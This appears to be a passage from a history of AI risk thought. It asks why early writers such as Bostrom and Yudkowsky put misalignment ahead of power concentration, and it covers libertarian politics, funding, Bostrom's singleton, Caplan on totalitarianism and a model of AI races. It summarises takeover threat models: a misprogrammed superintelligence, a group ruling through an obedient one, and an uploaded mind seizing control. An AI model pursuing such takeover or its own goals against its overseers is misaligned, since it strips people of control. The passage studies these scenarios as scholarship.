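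Critch and Russell also show that the differences between people disappear along with the power tradition. They quote Russell's earlier description of his model, in which one human and one machine stand for the human race and its machines, "each construed monolithically". Wiener's "we" also treats humanity as a single person, and a single person has nobody to use the machine against. Critch and Russell say that this view is no longer enough, and that most papers on large-scale risks have so far concentrated on one misaligned system. Their own classification includes criminals and states that use AI to do harm.

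The view of computers as a source of power developed outside AI safety, in computer ethics and in science and technology studies. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, treats Wiener as an early writer on the ethics of computing, a subject that philosophers and computer scientists turned into the field of computer ethics. Heims points to university departments of science and technology studies, which examine how technologies and societies shape each other. The political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", a standard text in that field, takes up Mumford's distinction between authoritarian and democratic technology. Researchers trained in these fields later helped to form AI ethics, so part of the gap that Roytburg and Miller measured between AI safety and AI ethics is older than both.

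Triclot argues that once the French stopped seeing the governing machine as a nightmare, as Dubarle had, it became one of the main ways they understood computers, as tools for the rational management of organisations. Dubarle joined a society for the study of cybernetics and later served on a committee on the terminology of operational research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations efficiently.

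### Politics or subject matter

The AI safety histories discussed here omit the power tradition's warnings about both business and government. Some critics of AI safety's ideology would expect a circle with many libertarians to ignore writers such as Noble and Weizenbaum, who blamed corporations and the armed forces. But the tradition also contained much that a libertarian could use. Dubarle warned of a state that plans everything, and the opponents of the national data centre feared federal officials. If libertarian politics explained the omissions, the histories should have kept these warnings about government.

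Despite this objection, the explanation could still hold if the founders' bias was in their outlook on technology rather than strictly in their politics. Mumford and Weizenbaum distrusted much of modern technology, while transhumanists hoped it would free people from illness and death. Someone with those hopes might not have read either man, whatever they thought about the state. However, the histories date from 2023 and are poor evidence of what Bostrom or Yudkowsky had read by 2000.

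The other reading is that the power tradition had little to offer people who were thinking about machines more capable than humans. This reading fits most of the tradition. The data-bank critics worried about filing systems, and Noble worried about machine tools. Wiener's answer to Dubarle depends on the machine being crude, so anyone who expected superintelligence could reasonably consider his answer outdated.

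Dubarle and Weizenbaum could both imagine very capable machines. Dubarle described one that outplays every human being at politics. Weizenbaum saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a machine could become, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, and that people should therefore never give it decisions that call for human judgement. Their most important difference from writers who worry about misalignment is that neither said much about a machine that pursues its own goals against the people who run it. A writer who assumes that the machine will obey is naturally more concerned with who controls it.

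The subject-matter reading is therefore the better of the two, provided the missing subject is independent goals and not intelligence. It is also a version of the inherited-theory explanation, since whether an advanced machine would have such goals is a theoretical question. It explains why someone worried about misalignment would cite the 1960 article and pass over Mumford, but not why so few people went on to ask Dubarle's question about a superhuman machine that obeys.

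## The politics of the Extropians and the Singularity Institute

The founders' politics could explain why so few people asked who would control an obedient superhuman AI. Many of the first people to discuss such AI on the internet distrusted governments and admired entrepreneurs. People with those views might examine an AI's goals closely but pay little attention to the company that owned it.

### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

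In 1988 Max O'Connor and Tom W. Bell, students at the University of Southern California, started a magazine called *Extropy*. O'Connor, a British philosopher, later renamed himself Max More. He and Bell also founded the Extropy Institute and helped run an email list, Extropians, for people interested in subjects such as space settlement, nanotechnology and freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them.

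Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier (2024), in *Cosmos-Politanism*, a history of transhumanist political thought, describe the Extropians as going further than most libertarians. Max More drew on Friedrich Hayek and Ayn Rand, but he criticised even libertarian parties because he thought change should come from individuals' behaviour. He held that economic success reflected moral superiority, and that concern for equality did not justify interfering with individual rights. Some Extropians wanted to keep a minimal state to provide police and a currency, but most were anarcho-capitalists, who want private companies to provide these and national defence. Tom Bell suggested starting with a settlement in international waters, since colonies in space might be a long way off.

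Anarcho-capitalists want companies to run the army, so they are unlikely to begin by worrying that a company could use AI to take control of one.

Nick Bostrom belonged to a different branch of the movement. In 1998 he and David Pearce, a British utilitarian, founded the World Transhumanist Association. Bell and Taillandier count him among the Extropians at the time, but say the new association wanted academic respectability and a wider range of political views. In the mid-2000s Bostrom founded a think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, with James Hughes, a sociologist who argued for a social-democratic form of transhumanism.

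Eliezer Yudkowsky came to the subject by a route closer to the Extropians. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, when he was 17. The Singularity is the point at which machines smarter than people begin to improve themselves rapidly and the future becomes unpredictable. On 1 January 2000 he posted a plan for reaching it to the Extropians list and two others. That July he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel.

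The institute's official mission until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He had changed his theory of how minds and goals work, and there is no sign that a change in his politics caused this. His politics might still have affected which other dangers he noticed.

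### Thiel's money

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the institute's best-known early donor. His first large contribution was to a fundraising drive between December 2005 and February 2006, when he matched other people's donations up to $100,000. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on a website about longevity, reports that he also joined the institute's advisory board and in May 2007 provided half of a $400,000 matching fund. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 in total. Thiel's contributions to the two matching funds make up less than a fifth of that total, and the rest is undated because the list does not give years.

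In 2012 Hughes described Thiel as the institute's principal backer and as an anarcho-capitalist. Thiel was also funding research on ageing and plans to build independent floating cities, and was the main funder of a group that supported Ron Paul, a libertarian Republican, for president. A libertarian therefore paid for a good part of the early work at the first organisation devoted to friendly AI.

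The dates are evidence against the idea that Thiel chose the Singularity Institute's subject. In June 2001, more than four years before Thiel first matched donations to the institute, Yudkowsky published the first full version of "Creating Friendly AI", a long document on how to give a self-improving machine goals that serve people. Hughes complained that Thiel's money had helped libertarians take control of transhumanist organisations, but he gave no example of Thiel influencing what the institute studied.

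Thiel's money could still have helped MIRI keep a priority that other donors would not have supported, because a few hundred thousand dollars matters a great deal to a small charity. Since then MIRI has received much more from others, including $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism, and $5.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given about $4,000 more than Thiel. (These totals include matching funds.) MIRI continued to put misalignment first while receiving money from all of these donors. But this is only weak evidence that Thiel's politics were irrelevant, because donors pick organisations whose priorities they already like.

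### Hughes's argument

Hughes's 2012 essay better explains how politics might have narrowed the subject. His explanation of why the Singularity appealed so much to libertarians depends on what its believers thought people could influence.

They thought the technology would arrive regardless of what anyone decided. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, insisted that the trends he had plotted had continued through wars, plagues and depressions. If so, the Singularity needs no public effort. They also thought governments were too slow and stupid to prevent a disaster. On these assumptions, the only people who can affect the outcome are the few computer scientists who write the goals of the first superintelligence.

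Hughes's argument suggests why these people worried about one danger more than another, though he did not ask that question himself. If governments can't act in time, there is little point in studying laws, public ownership or international inspections. If the first machine's goals determine everything that follows, those goals are the natural thing to study. The small group that builds the machine then looks like humanity's best hope, so the power it would hold seems more necessary than dangerous.

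In this version of the founder-politics explanation, each step would have seemed reasonable to someone who already accepted the previous one, and the explanation requires no conspiracy or bad faith.

Some of these steps are more political than others, though. Many Marxists have also believed in an inevitable future, so that belief is not unique to libertarians. Contempt for governments is much closer to libertarian politics. The last step depends on a theory about technology, which is that a fast takeoff would put the first superintelligence far ahead of everything else.

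Libertarian politics did not by itself lead people to expect a single decisive machine. The economist Robin Hanson, a libertarian-leaning member of the same circle, rejected that theory. Drexler, whom Bell and Taillandier class as a libertarian futurist, also rejected the picture of a single general agent.

Hughes was also a party to the quarrel he described. By his account, libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to take over the board of the World Transhumanist Association, and pushed out the left, his own side, in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, a leader of the floating-city movement. He called Yudkowsky's project messianic and a form of magical thinking. Hughes is a valuable witness because he knew these people well, but he stated their reasoning about governments in his own words and cited nobody who held it in that form.

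### How libertarian was the circle?

Hughes provided some of the best evidence against a simple libertarian explanation. He surveyed the association's members worldwide in 2003, 2005 and 2007, and found that those on the left outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. By 2007, when the association had about 5,000 members, 16% of respondents called themselves "technoprogressive", the label that left-wing transhumanists had adopted.

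These figures describe transhumanists in general, and the people who cared most about AI may have been different. Hughes reported that only a minority of transhumanists expected the Singularity by 2050, and that most Singularitarians were broadly libertarian. People who disliked Extropian politics also had a reason to join the association instead. If Hughes was right about 2009, a left-wing majority among the members did not stop a better-funded minority from taking control.

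Left-wing transhumanists first disagreed with the libertarians over whether governments should pay for research, regulate the safety of new technologies and guarantee everyone access to enhancements through universal health care. Later they argued over whether public policy could help prevent catastrophes. In Hughes's account, the left wanted different remedies and a fairer distribution of benefits, but it did not make control of superhuman machines its main concern either. This is evidence that politics influenced what people proposed to do about dangerous technology more than which danger they focused on.

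Bostrom is the most important counterexample. He repeatedly called on states and international bodies to coordinate against existential risks. He argued that markets would not address these risks, because protecting people in the distant future earns nobody a profit today, and that humanity could not learn by trial and error from a disaster that killed everyone. In 2002 he wrote that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the usual moral objection to violating a country's sovereignty. An Extropian would have disliked almost all of this, yet Bostrom became one of the two people most responsible for the attention that misalignment received.

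He has since gone further in the same direction. Truthdig's *Go West, Weird Man* (2024), by the philosopher Émile P. Torres, describes his proposal that the world seriously consider universal surveillance, with everyone wearing a tracking device, if technology ever allowed many individuals to destroy civilisation. Torres, a former member of the movement who now campaigns against it, finds the idea appalling. Someone whose choice of risks came from a libertarian distrust of the state would be unlikely to make this proposal.

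Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not reach their views independently, which makes the case less clear. Bostrom had spent time among the Extropians and could have picked up his list of dangers there while rejecting their economics. But Hughes's argument depends on contempt for governments, and Bostrom arrived at much the same priority without it.

### Trust in experts

Bell and Taillandier's history argues that transhumanists of every political kind, including both the libertarians and Bostrom, have expected more from changing human nature than from designing better institutions. They say transhumanists have also tended to rely on scientists or business leaders to identify humanity's future priorities. Bell and Taillandier call this vanguardism.

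People on the left held both attitudes before libertarians did. In Britain in the 1920s, the leading advocates were the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, a socialist, and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a Marxist. Haldane wrote that politics had always been the problem of finding institutions to suit human nature, but that selective breeding might one day make it possible to change human character as quickly as institutions. Both men wanted to replace capitalism and envisioned scientists taking the leading part in what followed.

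Applied to AI, this outlook can make concentrated power look like a solution. Bostrom's "singleton" is a single decision-making body at the highest level in the world, which might be a government or an AI. Bell and Taillandier read his version as a system, more competent than any human ruler, that could settle conflicts between states that existing institutions can't. If such a system is going to hold supreme power, the most urgent question is whether its goals are good. People who think this way do consider power, but they expect someone or something to have a great deal of it and concentrate on making sure that the holder is benevolent.

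This version of the founder-politics explanation seems better than the libertarian one. It covers Bostrom as well as Yudkowsky, and it explains why they prioritized misalignment over power concentration, while most accounts of the founders' ideology explain only their interest in the far future. Bell and Taillandier note that some libertarian transhumanists even attacked the singleton as the ultimate "AI vanguardism".

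This explanation's weakness is that trust in experts is common. Many economists, doctors and central bankers also prefer technical solutions and think well-informed people should have more say, yet they have not become preoccupied with misaligned machines. Such trust could have mattered only when combined with a theory that one machine might gain supreme power.

Taillandier's other work also suggests that transhumanists had no single politics that could explain their choice of risks. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, finds several partly conflicting liberal ideas of what drives history, including the unlimited freedom of the individual, the market's ability to organise knowledge, and the rational adding-up of people's interests over the long term. The last is closest to Bostrom's reasoning about future generations. Her essay *From Boundless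 Expansion to Existential Threat* distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative visions, which range from promises of revolutionary change to the prevention of catastrophe. These distinctions help explain how people who began by celebrating new technology came to include some who feared it, but they do less to explain why those people feared one catastrophe more than another.

### Safety as a strategy

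Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, makes the more hostile argument that safety was partly a way to make transhumanism respectable. She cites a 2002 strategy document in which Hughes advised transhumanists to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed. In her view, warnings about emerging technologies protected the movement from criticism while it continued to promote them.

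The timing is a problem for this explanation of where the concern with misalignment came from, because "Creating Friendly AI" and Bostrom's first paper on human extinction both date from 2001, before Hughes gave his advice. Hughes also recommended fairness, not just safety. If respectability had been the main aim, fair distribution would have served it at least as well, and it is much closer to a concern about power. A theory about public relations doesn't explain why the founders emphasized safety far more.

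Gleiberman also examines Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which argues that if humanity could spread through a large region of space, colonising it one second earlier would add more than 10^29 lives. Bostrom concluded that safety matters even more than speed, because a short delay would lose only a small fraction of the possible future, while an existential catastrophe could lose nearly all of it. Gleiberman thinks this reasoning moves attention and money from present problems to speculative ones, which suits founders who want these technologies and funders who invest in them.

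She is right that "Astronomical Waste" favours the far future over the present, but it gives no reason to prioritise misalignment over tyranny. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes any outcome that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. A dictatorship that used obedient AI to rule for ever fits this definition as well as a machine that killed everyone, and both are about equally speculative.

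Another part of her case does bear on that choice. People who want superintelligence may prefer to worry about a fault that engineers could fix, because the project could then continue. Asking whether anyone should hold so much power could lead people to conclude that nobody should build it. This could well have influenced the Singularity Institute when it still planned to build a superintelligence itself. But by 2023 Yudkowsky was publicly calling for a halt to advanced AI development, and he still gave misalignment as his main reason. If wanting to build a superintelligence had kept him interested in misalignment, his interest should have faded when he stopped wanting to build one.

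### The critique by Gebru and Torres

The broadest ideological critique came in 2024 from Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their paper, which DAIR introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that much of companies' motivation for building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual task) goes back to twentieth-century eugenics.

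Most of this concerns why people want to build such systems and has no direct bearing on which danger they fear. The most relevant claim is about the language of safety. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, quotes Gebru and Torres as saying that companies can present themselves as guardians of humanity's future while "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability".

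Later research gives this some support. De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied the public safety documents of leading AI companies and concluded that how the companies write about safety strengthens their legitimacy. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that treating superintelligence as inevitable puts superintelligence ahead of democratic governance and corporate accountability. It cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research focused on alignment.

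The leading AI companies that grew out of these debates did not exist when Yudkowsky began writing about friendly AI, so their interests can explain why the priority on misalignment lasted but not why it began. Those interests could sustain the priority even if the companies shared no ideology. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres agrees that profit drives Microsoft and Google, but thinks ideology is just as important to the wider AI race.

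Another of Gebru's claims comes closer to the founders' own priorities. TIME reports that she and Torres think these ideologies dispose people to tolerate almost anything, including extreme inequality, if it makes safe AI slightly more likely. That would be a reason to put misalignment above power concentration. The reasoning works for temporary inequality, because a bad century is small beside millions of good years, but not for permanent tyranny, which by the same arithmetic would be one of the worst things that could happen.

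The movement's shared ideology can also explain only so much, because Torres's own description of it includes people with opposite expectations of AI. "Doomers" expect a superhuman AI to kill everyone unless its designers succeed at something very difficult, while "accelerationists" expect paradise. The roboticist Hans Moravec, an early influence on the movement, cheerfully concluded that the human race was in its last century. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has argued that digital minds are a natural next step in evolution and that people should let them be free. Yudkowsky read many of the same books but drew nearly the opposite conclusion about what the machines would do. Their common outlook helps to explain why they all thought superhuman AI was important, but not why they disagreed about it. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks more generally whether the label is informative,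 and it explains very little about the choice between risks.

### Public and private power

Fear of concentrated power, usually that of governments, is one of the main reasons libertarians hold their views, so it is odd to accuse them of ignoring it altogether. A more careful version of the explanation would be that the founders' politics led them to overlook private power but not state power.

The Extropians fit this description well in some respects. They hoped private companies would provide police and armies, and trusted competition to keep those companies honest, since a customer who disliked one protection company could hire another. That safeguard fails if one company owns an AI system that no rival can match, because customers then have no comparable company to hire.

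The Extropians could have seen the risk of AI concentrating power without holding left-wing politics. Max More cited the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for its picture of many communities trying out different ways to live. Earlier in the same book, Nozick argues that when private protection companies compete, one will tend to become dominant in each territory and turn into a kind of state. An Extropian who had read Nozick and expected superhuman machines had most of the ideas needed to imagine a company using AI to rule everyone.

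By 2020, Bostrom and two colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, had recognised that drastic technological change would probably benefit economic elites and powerful states. They advised anyone who disliked large shifts in wealth and power to value continuity. Bell and Taillandier consider the implications conservative, because preserving the current balance of power also preserves the position of those who already have most of it. A critic on the left would object to the remedy Bostrom and his colleagues proposed, which takes today's distribution as the starting point, rather than to their view of the danger.

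If libertarianism had led the early writers to overlook only private power, we would expect them to have warned often about governments with superhuman machines and seldom about companies. Bostrom's 2001 paper on extinction fits this, since it lists totalitarian mind control as a hazard. But if the early writers said little about either, or worried about a small private group as readily as about a state, their libertarianism would not explain the pattern.

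## What early AI risk writers said about power, 2000 to 2014

In 2002 Nick Bostrom warned that a small group might rule the world through the first superintelligence, so critics who say that the early AI risk writers ignored power are wrong. They could more fairly complain that he gave this danger only three sentences, and that few people in the founding circle wrote much more about it over the next twelve years. The early writers did more work on some other forms of power, particularly the pressures of competition.

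### Bostrom's list

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted the worst possible disasters into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much beyond their present condition. In a "shriek", they or their successors develop further, but achieve only a narrow part of what would have been desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses the things people value. Within each group, he listed the dangers roughly in order of probability.

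| Danger | Group and rank | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone | Bangs, 4th | 90 words |
| Badly programmed superintelligence takes over and pursues faulty goals | Shrieks, 2nd | 20 words |
| Misguided world government, or another static order, stops progress | Crunches, 2nd | 130 words |
| An uploaded human mind takes over | Shrieks, 1st | 240 words |
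| Repressive world regime | Shrieks, 3rd | 110 words |
| Competition erodes human values | Whimpers, 1st | 180 words, plus an appendix of 700 |

Bostrom supposed that it might become possible to copy a person's brain into a computer, with their memories and values intact, before anyone built human-level AI. The uploaded person could then run faster, add hardware and redesign themselves, and each improvement would make the next one easier. If this happened suddenly, one person could become superhuman while everyone else stayed much the same, and could prevent anyone else from uploading. The future might then reflect the preferences of one egoist. This is closer to power concentration than to misalignment, because no engineer has given a machine the wrong goals.

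Bostrom's entry on a repressive regime first describes an intolerant world government with mistaken religious or ethical convictions. He added that a small group could form such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. The future might then reflect only the "idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers". This scenario is almost exactly what 80,000 Hours now means by AI-enabled power concentration. The passage also counts against the idea that libertarian politics led the early writers to overlook private power, since owners and designers need not be government officials.

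Bostrom later became famous for his work on misalignment, but in this list his three entries about people or movements that come to dominate the world are about four times as long as his two entries about badly programmed superintelligence. Length is a crude measure of emphasis. He referred readers elsewhere for more on badly programmed superintelligence, and half of the entry on misguided world government is about societies that stagnate for other reasons.

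The list is much better on dangers than on remedies. Bostrom recommended more research, international cooperation and developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. None of his recommendations was aimed at a group that controlled a superintelligence. The closest was his remark that traditions that help democracies prosper are worth cultivating. He also thought there was a strong case for developing surveillance "as vigorously as possible", because it would help to enforce rules on dangerous technologies. But he had said earlier in the paper that advanced surveillance could make a bad world government permanent.

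### Competition and the singleton

Bostrom wrote at greatest length about a danger in which nobody seizes power. He outlined it in the appendix to the 2002 paper and developed it in a 2004 essay, "The Future of Human Evolution".

Bostrom argued that digital minds could evolve very fast because they could copy themselves almost instantly. Some, which he called hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on things that people value but that earn nothing, such as play. Minds that spent nothing on hobbies would grow faster. If property rights held perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they had but own an ever smaller share of the world. If property rights were weaker, more efficient competitors would take the hobbyists' resources, and the hobbyists would die out. A society could tax the other minds to protect hobbyists, but societies without the tax would then outgrow it. Bostrom concluded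 that the only way out might be a singleton, a single world authority, because it could change what competition rewards everywhere at once.

This is a precursor of gradual disempowerment, although Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when institutions no longer need people, while Bostrom asked what kinds of mind would survive. It also had sympathetic readers close to Yudkowsky. Bostrom shared the essay on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity that Yudkowsky had started, and said he had left it half-written since 2001. Wilson (2004) replied that it covered much of what he had been trying to explain himself.

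Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, applied the same reasoning to AI safety. He compared AI systems to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral genetic material that lost most of their genes in a laboratory because shorter strands copied faster. An AI system that respects human life and property might likewise lose to systems that don't, which would then turn human settlements into raw materials. On this view, even a perfectly aligned machine is not enough if its owner has to compete with people who have built a system with fewer constraints.

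In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) set out the general case for and against a singleton, a single supreme authority that could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. Bostrom thought one would probably form eventually.

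He presented a good singleton as a solution to four problems. It could prevent dangerous arms races, stop a race to colonise space from using up the resources there, and steer evolution away from bad outcomes. It could also prevent a state, an elite group or an individual from gaining a decisive lead in a technology such as superintelligence and using it to harm everyone else or take enormous wealth.

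The last of these is an odd remedy for power concentration. Bostrom recognised that the elite might form a singleton, and argued that a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. That may be true of a world authority with good rules, but it moves the problem to whoever designs and controls the authority, and Bostrom says little in the paper about how to keep them honest.

Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton could go wrong. A badly run state today may lose ground to its rivals, and its people can emigrate or copy a neighbour's reforms. None of these remedies would exist under a bad singleton, and surveillance and mind control might make it last for ever. His main safeguard was that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within it, though a bad one would have no reason to do so.

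### Totalitarianism with AI in a footnote

The longest early discussion of tyranny came from outside the group that worked on AI. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, wrote on the economics website Econlib (2005) that Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic had asked him to contribute to a book on threats to humanity. In the book, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism is 16 pages long and Yudkowsky's chapter on AI is 38.

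Caplan argued that poor performance did not bring down the worst regimes of the twentieth century. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of people starved. The regimes softened after the two men died because their successors, who had seen that freer countries were richer and happier, were less willing to sacrifice lives and wealth. A regime could keep its future leaders loyal by cutting the country off, as North Korea has, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to fall behind and no freer country for anyone to compare it with.

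New technology could also help a totalitarian regime stay in power. Caplan thought the greatest threat to such a regime was a secret sceptic who rose through the party, so surveillance mattered less than readers of Orwell might expect. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify these sceptics. Life extension could remove the problem of succession altogether, and he thought Stalin and Mao might still be in power if they had had it.

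Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if it falls to one. These estimates do not fit the rest of his chapter. They imply at most a one-in-five chance of a single world government, since a fifth of 25% is already 5%, yet he also wrote that one seemed likely to emerge over a few centuries.

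His remedies were to keep countries politically separate, let individuals use new technologies freely and closely watch how governments use them. He also warned that people could use exaggerated fears of other catastrophes to argue for world government. Bostrom's case for a singleton is open to that objection.

AI appears in the chapter only in a footnote. Bostrom had suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could let one country or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan, the libertarian who wrote most about tyranny, answered that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could monopolize the breakthrough long enough to do so. He therefore dismissed AI as a cause of tyranny because of a judgement about how quickly technology spreads. If he was right, no single company or machine would get far enough ahead to rule the world.

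That same year Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, told an audience of people who worked on catastrophic risks that their community had a "strong libertarian bias". His example was another speaker's remark that the risks of government were severe. Hughes wanted the community to take global governance more seriously because he thought anarchy was risky too. The disagreement shows that people in these circles did argue about political power, but mostly about whether governments would prevent catastrophes or cause them.

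### Races to build the first AI

In a conference paper on arms control from around 2010, Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), argued that countries racing to build superhuman AI would have unusually strong reasons to cooperate, since a careless winner could destroy itself along with everyone else. According to MIRI, he was still a research fellow there when he contributed to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a mathematical model of such a race that Bostrom's institute published. The model assumes that several teams want to build the first AI and that each can go faster by taking less care.

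Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

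Armstrong and his co-authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, se.
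- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster.

The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

In this formula, more teams make the race more dangerous because a team with many rivals probably won't win anyway, so it has little to lose by taking fewer precautions. With µ at 2 and e at 1, two teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. With five teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk is 60%. Halving the enmity between the five reduces the risk to 20%.

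More surprisingly, information can increase the risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team has to worry that the team just behind it will overtake by taking less care. The leader therefore cuts its safety until the second team would find overtaking too risky. That happens when the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by e. With e at 1, a leader only half a point ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster. On average, again with µ at 2 and e at 1, two fully informed teams face a 42% risk, compared with none for two teams with no information. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because weak teams know they must take risks to win.

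These results have exceptions. Extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than recklessness. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and when there are many teams, the best one is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could build trust, share technology or agree on common aims. They thought the best way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge.

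In this model, power concentration is a reason for teams to take risks but not a bad outcome in itself. A team might have high enmity because it expects a rival to use AI to dominate everyone. Yet if that rival wins and its AI works as intended, the outcome doesn't count as a disaster in the model, however much the losers suffer. If all the teams merged, the race would end and a single organisation would control the most powerful technology in the world. Leaving out the harms of concentrated power is reasonable in a model of accidents, but anyone who based policy on the model alone would treat a monopoly as the safest outcome.

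### The multipolar chapter and a survey of remedies

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is best known for the argument that one AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, but one of its fifteen chapters considers a multipolar outcome, in which many systems or their owners hold power. Bostrom compared human workers to horses, whose numbers collapsed once cars and tractors could do their work. If machines could do every job more cheaply, wages would fall below what people need to live on, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. The economy would grow so much that people with even a little capital might become rich, while those with none would depend on charity or the state. Companies could copy digital workers whenever they needed more, so those workers would earn barely enough to keep running.

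The chapter is mainly about incomes and the lives of digital workers, and much less about who would govern. It also returns to the idea that a singleton might form later, perhaps by treaty, and end the competition. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom proposes a remedy for private power. He argues that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, and suggests that companies could promise in advance to share profits above some enormous sum.

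Kaj Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reviewed dozens of proposed responses to AI risk in a survey that MIRI issued in 2013 and a physics journal later published. They divided the proposals into actions by society, external constraints on AI systems, and ways of designing the systems' motives. Regulation was one of the social proposals. The survey also covered an "AI nanny", a moderately superhuman system that would watch over the world and prevent anyone from building something more advanced until people understood the dangers better. Such a system would be another singleton, and this remedy for misalignment would create enormous power. The survey is mostly about controlling machines, with little on controlling the people who own them.

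### Named and seldom pursued

| Text | Power discussed | Depth | Remedy or later research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom on existential risks, 2002 | State, private, AI-held, competitive | A few sentences to a few paragraphs each, plus an appendix on competition | General advice on cooperation; none for a group that controls a superintelligence |
| Bostrom on evolution, 2004 | Competitive | Full essay | A singleton that changes what competition rewards |
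| Bostrom on the singleton, 2005 | State, private, AI-held | Short paper; one item on elites | A good singleton, formed early |
| Caplan in Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008 | State | Full chapter; AI in a footnote | Separate countries and limits on governments; little dedicated research |
| Shulman on arms control, around 2010 | State, competitive | Conference paper | Agreements between states; the racing model |
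| Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | Competitive | Short technical report | Trust, mergers and shared technology; others later extended the model |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013 | AI-held, some state and competitive | Brief passages in a long survey | Regulation or an AI nanny, among many others |
| Multipolar chapter of *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Competitive, private | One chapter | A later singleton; shared profits, proposed elsewhere in the book |

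The writers named all four kinds of power, so the claim that they never noticed power is false, but they pursued some kinds much further than others. Competition was the subject of an essay, a model and a book chapter. One chapter covered tyranny by a state, which the chapter's author thought had little to do with AI. Nobody in the table wrote a text mainly about a private group with an obedient superintelligence, although Bostrom described that case in 2002 and again in 2005.

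Caplan's chapter did not lead to much. *Stable totalitarianism*, a much later overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies nobody whose work focuses entirely on the problem. It estimates that between $10 million and $100 million goes to somewhat related work, such as protecting human rights and resisting the decline of democracies. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* ranks the problem below the organisation's top priorities, partly because 80,000 Hours knows of fewer promising ways to work on it. By contrast, the Singularity Institute employed people to work on misalignment throughout this period, which gave that idea a large advantage over Caplan's.

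Libertarian politics explains this pattern poorly. It fits Caplan, who wanted individual freedom and scrutiny of governments, but Bostrom worried about private owners as well as states and did more than anyone else in the table to raise the subject. The trust in experts that Bell and Taillandier describe fits better, because Bostrom repeatedly proposed a single good authority as the remedy for problems of power.

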